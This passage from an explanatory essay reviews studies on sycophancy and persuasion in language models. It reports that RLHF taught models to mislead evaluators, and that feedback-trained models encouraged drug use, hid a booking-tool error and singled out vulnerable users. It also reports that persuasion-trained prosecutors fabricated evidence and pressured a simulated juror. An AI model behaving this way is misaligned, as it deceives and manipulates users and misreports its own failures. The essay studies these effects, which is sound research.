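Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. Most of the sycophancy was already there after supervised fine-tuning, so Yang and colleagues attribute it more to developers' choice of training data than to people's preferences.

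That conclusion may understate the effect of training on approval. Developers often use existing chatbots to write the example responses for supervised fine-tuning, and a new model that imitates an approval-trained chatbot can pick up its agreeableness without being trained on ratings itself. The effect of preference training also depends on why one response in each pair counts as better, so ranking pairs by accuracy would teach a model something different from ranking them by users' thumbs-up.

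*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two behaviours that a single score can mix together. The first is deferring to a claim that appears alongside the question. All the models tested did this before any post-training, and they already gave more weight to a professor than to an unreliable source. The second is dropping an answer after the user replies, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Models without post-training mostly kept their answers, while every post-trained version dropped them more often than the model it came from, even when it had held them with equal certainty.

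Giving way to objections is the greater handicap for a persuader. Model versions that had only had supervised fine-tuning already did this, which is consistent with Yang and colleagues' view that the problem starts before preference training. But Yao and colleagues also cite an experiment in which it grew mainly during preference training, so its origin isn't settled.

The two studies seem to disagree about models without post-training. In Yang and colleagues' pressure test, these models gave up 59% to 78% of their correct answers, more than they did after supervised fine-tuning. The wording of the objections may explain the difference. Yang and colleagues proposed another answer and escalated to justifications and citations, whereas the plain "Are you sure?" gave the model no other answer to copy. Models without post-training also tend to ramble, and the researchers had to discard many incoherent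 responses.

### Earning approval by seeming right

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied whether approval training teaches a model to look right without being right. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the common form of approval training. In one task, a version of Meta's Llama 2 read a long story, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it with two reward models. One imitated people's judgments of such arguments, and the other was based on the general preferences of users on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' responses.

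In the other task, a model wrote short programs. There were too few human judgments to train a reward model, so the model was rewarded when a program passed its two simplest tests. This was a reasonable stand-in for human judgment, since the people who later checked the programs mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

The researchers then paid 35 people to judge the answers about stories, at three minutes per answer, and 10 students to judge the programs, at ten minutes per program. The evaluators earned more for judging correctly. The false positive rate is the share of wrong responses that the evaluators accepted as correct.

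| Task and reward | False positives before training | After training | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, judgments of arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | 24.1 |
| Stories, general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% | 23.5 |
| Programs, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 18.3 |

The paper's summary gives the rises as 24.1% and 18.3%, but they are percentage points. Evaluators' overall approval rate also rose by 6.0 to 14.3 points, although the models had barely become more accurate.

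This result is closer to persuasion, since the model got better at convincing people of wrong answers. It isn't about sycophancy, because the evaluators had no opinion that the model could agree with. Wen and colleagues noticed that before training, the model sometimes began by defending one answer and finished by defending the other, and that its arguments were more consistent after training. This would count against the interference hypothesis if the model had had a chance to yield, but the evaluators couldn't object.

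### What the reanalysis found

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a 2026 blog post by Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll for the machine-learning conference ICLR, reexamines the original code and casts doubt on how the model learned this. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), but during training the code cut the input to fewer than 500. GPT-4o compared the cut stories with the full ones and judged that about 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model received the question, the answers and the argument, but none of the story.

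Under these conditions, the model could seldom work out the right answer and the reward model couldn't identify it, so almost the only way to earn more reward was to make the argument sound better. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original training, the model gave the same answer letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

They then switched to Llama 3.1, which accepts much longer texts, gave both models the full stories, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49%, about chance, to 72%. The model had learned to earn approval by answering correctly, presumably because it could now work out the right answer and the reward model could check it.

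The reanalysis retrained the model in only one of the three settings, the one with stories and general preferences, and involved no human evaluators, so it neither confirms nor refutes the published false positive rates. A model that is right 72% of the time could also have become more convincing when it is wrong, but nobody measured this.

In a further test, Chandna and colleagues kept the newer model but cut the stories again and hid them from the reward model. Accuracy stayed close to guessing, as they expected, but they didn't see the sign of cheating they were looking for, which was accuracy falling while the reward rose. They attribute the original pattern entirely to the missing information, but removing the information again didn't reproduce it, so the change of model or the added reasoning must have mattered too. In the programming task, where the code cut about a third of the problem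 descriptions, they didn't retrain the model.

According to ICLR Blogposts, the original researchers consider the missing information part of the design, because real evaluators also have limited information. They have argued that people can't check a long article in a few minutes, and that popular training software commonly cuts long inputs. But the evaluators in their own experiment had the story, and someone with three minutes can check a quotation or two against it, which a reward model can't do without the story. The paper also presented the setup as standard practice and didn't mention the cuts, so readers couldn't take them into account.

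The experiment supports the narrower claim that approval training can teach a model to argue convincingly for wrong answers when the evaluator can't tell which answers are correct. It doesn't show how often ordinary approval training creates that situation.

### Approval from the users themselves

Carroll also co-led an earlier study that found much more manipulation, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Paid raters have less at stake in a conversation than the user does, and a user who feels validated or hears good news may approve of a response that harms them.

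The model learned different behaviors depending on what users wanted. Some users had a strong wish, such as returning to drug use, and gave a thumbs-up if the model supported it, so the model learned to encourage them. When users asked about politics, the model inferred their opinion from the question and learned to agree strongly with it, however extreme it was.

Other users were unsure whether to do something harmful, such as try smoking. In this simulation, those who went ahead had a good experience and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the harms, which greatly increased the share of users who went ahead. When a booking tool failed, the model sometimes hid the error by questioning whether the user should make the trip.

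So the same kind of reward produced sycophancy with users who had made up their minds and persuasion with users who had not. The invented table left out this possibility because it gave each response a single, immediate rating. When later ratings also count, changing a user's belief earns more reward whenever the user will be more pleased afterward. Approval training can then make a model more persuasive, but only toward positions that lead to higher ratings, so it does little to train the model to defend the driving charge to somebody who dislikes it.

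Williams and colleagues also found that the model could learn to behave harmfully only with the users who rewarded it. In the simulated therapy conversations, it learned to encourage vulnerable users even when they made up only 2% of the total, and it behaved normally with everyone else. Training on approval had therefore rewarded a form of listener modelling. However, vulnerable users were easier to identify than they would be in real life, because their descriptions included hints that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot.

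Language models played all the users, and the researchers call the setup with undecided users unrealistic. The experiments show that the incentive can make models manipulative, but not whether it has done so in commercial chatbots. They also suggest that standard tests could miss the manipulation, since the manipulative models often scored no higher on sycophancy than before training.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. It began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI later wrote that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Routine tests had looked good and users in a small trial had liked the new version, but some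 expert testers had felt that something was slightly off.

The account fits the simulations, but OpenAI changed several things at once and didn't publish how much each one contributed. The account also covers only how the model responded to users' existing views and feelings. Nobody appears to have tested whether the withdrawn version was better or worse at changing people's minds.

### Rewarding belief change directly

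In the large UK persuasion trials, Hackenburg and colleagues trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a participant's opinion would change. At each turn, the chatbot wrote 12 or 20 possible replies, and the reward model chose the one it predicted would be most persuasive. They separately trained open models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations.

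| Method | Models | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model chooses the reply | Open | +2.32 |
| Reward model chooses the reply | Commercial | +0.63 |
| Imitation of persuasive conversations | Open | +0.26 (not significant) |

With the reward model choosing its replies, an 8-billion-parameter Llama moved people about 9 points instead of about 6, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The gain for commercial models was less consistent, at −0.08 points in one study and +0.80 in the next, with a weighted average of +0.63. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that commercial models write more uniform replies, so the reward model has less to choose from.

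Imitation may have failed because a conversation can change someone's opinion a lot for reasons other than the chatbot's skill. Some participants are more open to persuasion than others, and copying what a chatbot wrote to them won't make the next person equally open. The reward model avoids part of this problem because it compares different replies to the same person at the same point in the conversation.

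Supplying information was the main source of persuasion in these trials, but it explains little of the reward model's benefit. Using the reward model to choose replies added 1.15 checkable claims per conversation to the open models. At the researchers' estimate of 0.30 points per claim, the extra claims would account for only about 0.35 points of the 2.32-point benefit. The reward model may have picked more relevant claims, or replies that suited the participant better. The share of claims that were accurate fell slightly, by 2.2 percentage points.

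This method leaves the chatbot unchanged. The chatbot could already write the more persuasive replies, and the reward model only selected them. The gain therefore shows that selecting replies with a reward for belief change makes them more persuasive, but not how training on that reward would change a model.

Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, trained the model itself. Two small Qwen models played prosecutors in cases from London's Old Bailey court, with a fixed list of evidence for each case, and tried to convince a juror played by a larger Qwen model. Apart from a small bonus for correct formatting, the reward was the change in the juror's belief that the defendant should be convicted. A stubborn juror's belief started at 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Before training, the two prosecutors raised this belief by 0.49 and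 0.37. After 100 training steps, both raised it by 0.86, close to the maximum of 0.90.

The models did this largely by making things up. Training against the stubborn juror raised invented claims from about one per case to more than six. Training against a juror who began undecided produced less fabrication, so the stubborn juror's resistance seems to have increased it. The models also became worse at recognising their own inventions when asked about them, so some of the fabrication was probably confusion rather than deceit.

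The training also made the prosecutors more coercive, with messages such as "I urge you to update your belief". A human juror would be unlikely to change their mind because of such a message, so some of the 0.86 may not carry over to people.

Logical appeals were also associated with larger belief changes, but the reward didn't distinguish them from invented evidence. When Wei and colleagues deducted 0.3 from the reward for each type of deceptive or coercive strategy in a conversation, the models used 55% to 57% fewer of these strategies after 200 steps. With this penalty, their persuasiveness improved by only about a quarter. Rewarding belief change, like rewarding approval, reinforces falsehoods when nobody checks the facts, so switching from one signal to the other wouldn't by itself make a model more honest.

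### Making a listener feel heard without moving them

A reward for belief change has to exclude credit for listeners who were favourable from the start. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, do this by rewarding the change in a simulated listener's state after each turn. They put three yes-or-no questions to the model playing the listener and average its leaning toward "yes" into a score *B* between −1 and 1. The reward at turn *t*, and its total over a conversation of *T* turns, are

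$$r_t=\frac{B_t-B_{t-1}}{2}\qquad\qquad \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t=\frac{B_T-B_0}{2}$$

The intermediate steps cancel out, so a persuader gains nothing by annoying a listener and then winning them back, or by drawing out a conversation with someone who already agrees.

One of the three questions is whether the listener has become more open to the proposal. The other two are whether the persuader has understood the listener's worries and whether it is persuasive. Those two concern opinions about the persuader, so two thirds of this "belief" reward resembles approval. The researchers also add rewards based on the listener's final decision and a judge's score for strategy. Together, these keep the persuader from building goodwill without ever asking for a commitment.

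Before this training, the persuader, a small Qwen model already post-trained as an assistant, made listeners feel that it understood their worries. Its average on that question rose from near −1 to about +0.3 over the conversation, but its averages for persuasiveness and openness stayed negative, a difference that a single score would have hidden. After training, all three averages reached about +0.7. Making the simulated listeners feel understood was thus not enough to move them, and the model still had to learn to persuade them.

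The reward for the final decision also mattered. The trained persuader won full acceptance in 52.5% of scenarios, compared with 19.2% for a version trained only on the turn-by-turn reward. That version had learned to make listeners receptive but not to get them to commit, and another 37.5% of its conversations ended in conditional acceptance.

The trained persuader opened by asking about the listener's concerns about 80% of the time and turned to concrete plans later. In the UK trials with people, telling models to listen first had made them less persuasive. Listening had an advantage in the simulation because Liu and colleagues gave each simulated listener a hidden reason for resisting and designed it to react badly to pressure and repetition. Their results show that a model trained on belief change can learn to model its listener when doing so makes the listener easier to persuade, which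 may happen less reliably with real people.

### Two versions of GPT-4o

Two versions of GPT-4o provide a natural experiment on post-training, because Hackenburg and colleagues believe that they are the same size and differ only in their post-training. The August 2024 version moved people's opinions by 8.62 points in the UK trials, and the March 2025 version moved them by 11.76. A direct comparison within one study puts the difference at 3.50 points. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that training a model with ten times the computing power would add only 1.59 points.

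The later version's gain would be evidence against interference if OpenAI had trained it to be more agreeable, but would fit the interference hypothesis if OpenAI had made it less agreeable. Finding out which happened requires giving both versions the same sycophancy test, and no published study appears to have done so. Complaints about the April 2025 update don't show how agreeable the later version in the trials was, because the update came out almost a month after it. The comparison therefore doesn't support any conclusion about agreement training.

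Even with a matching pair of sycophancy scores, other explanations would remain possible. The later version's share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower. When instructed to supply information, that version made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, and its lead over the older one was largest under those instructions. OpenAI may have made the model more likely to produce facts and figures, which could make it more persuasive regardless of any change in its agreeableness.

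### The experiment that nobody seems to have run

To test interference directly, researchers would train a model to agree with people and then measure how well it argues against people who resist. No such experiment appears to have been published, but two experiments come close to testing parts of this.

*Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) examines training somewhat like training on approval. Training for warmth raised models' error rates by 7.6 percentage points on ordinary questions and by 11.0 when the prompt also contained a user's belief. Warmth isn't the same as agreement, but training for it here also made the models somewhat more likely to agree with users. The models answered questions and didn't try to persuade anyone.

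*Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (2025) covers a similar argument. It has models debate each other, rather than people, and varies how sycophantic each debater is along a scale. Instructions set these levels, so the sycophantic and stubborn debaters have the same training. A model instructed to be agreeable may be able to argue perfectly well when the instruction changes, while a model trained to agree might not.

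Hackenburg and colleagues' method would be a cheap way to start. Researchers could collect conversations in which participants rate the chatbot's responses and report their opinions before and after, then train one reward model to predict the ratings and another to predict the opinion change. In new conversations with people who oppose the driving charge, the same chatbot would write 12 replies at each turn. The approval model would select the reply for some participants, the belief-change model would select it for others, and the rest would get one picked at random.

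If the replies chosen for approval conceded more and moved people less than random ones, then pleasing an opponent would conflict with persuading them within a single reply. If they moved people more than random ones, then rewarding approval would also reward some of what makes a reply persuasive. The researchers would also need to include supporters of the charge for comparison, because the two reward models might choose similar replies for people who already agree and different ones only for people who resist.

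Choosing among replies can't show whether a model acquires a lasting habit of giving way. To test that, researchers would have to train two copies of a model, one on approval and one on belief change, and have both argue the same side with the same kinds of opponents. The copies should start from a model that has learned to hold a conversation with as little approval training as possible. A finished chatbot has already had so much that a little more might change nothing, even if the original training did considerable harm. Such a starting point is hard to find because much of the agreeableness in open models was already there before preference training.
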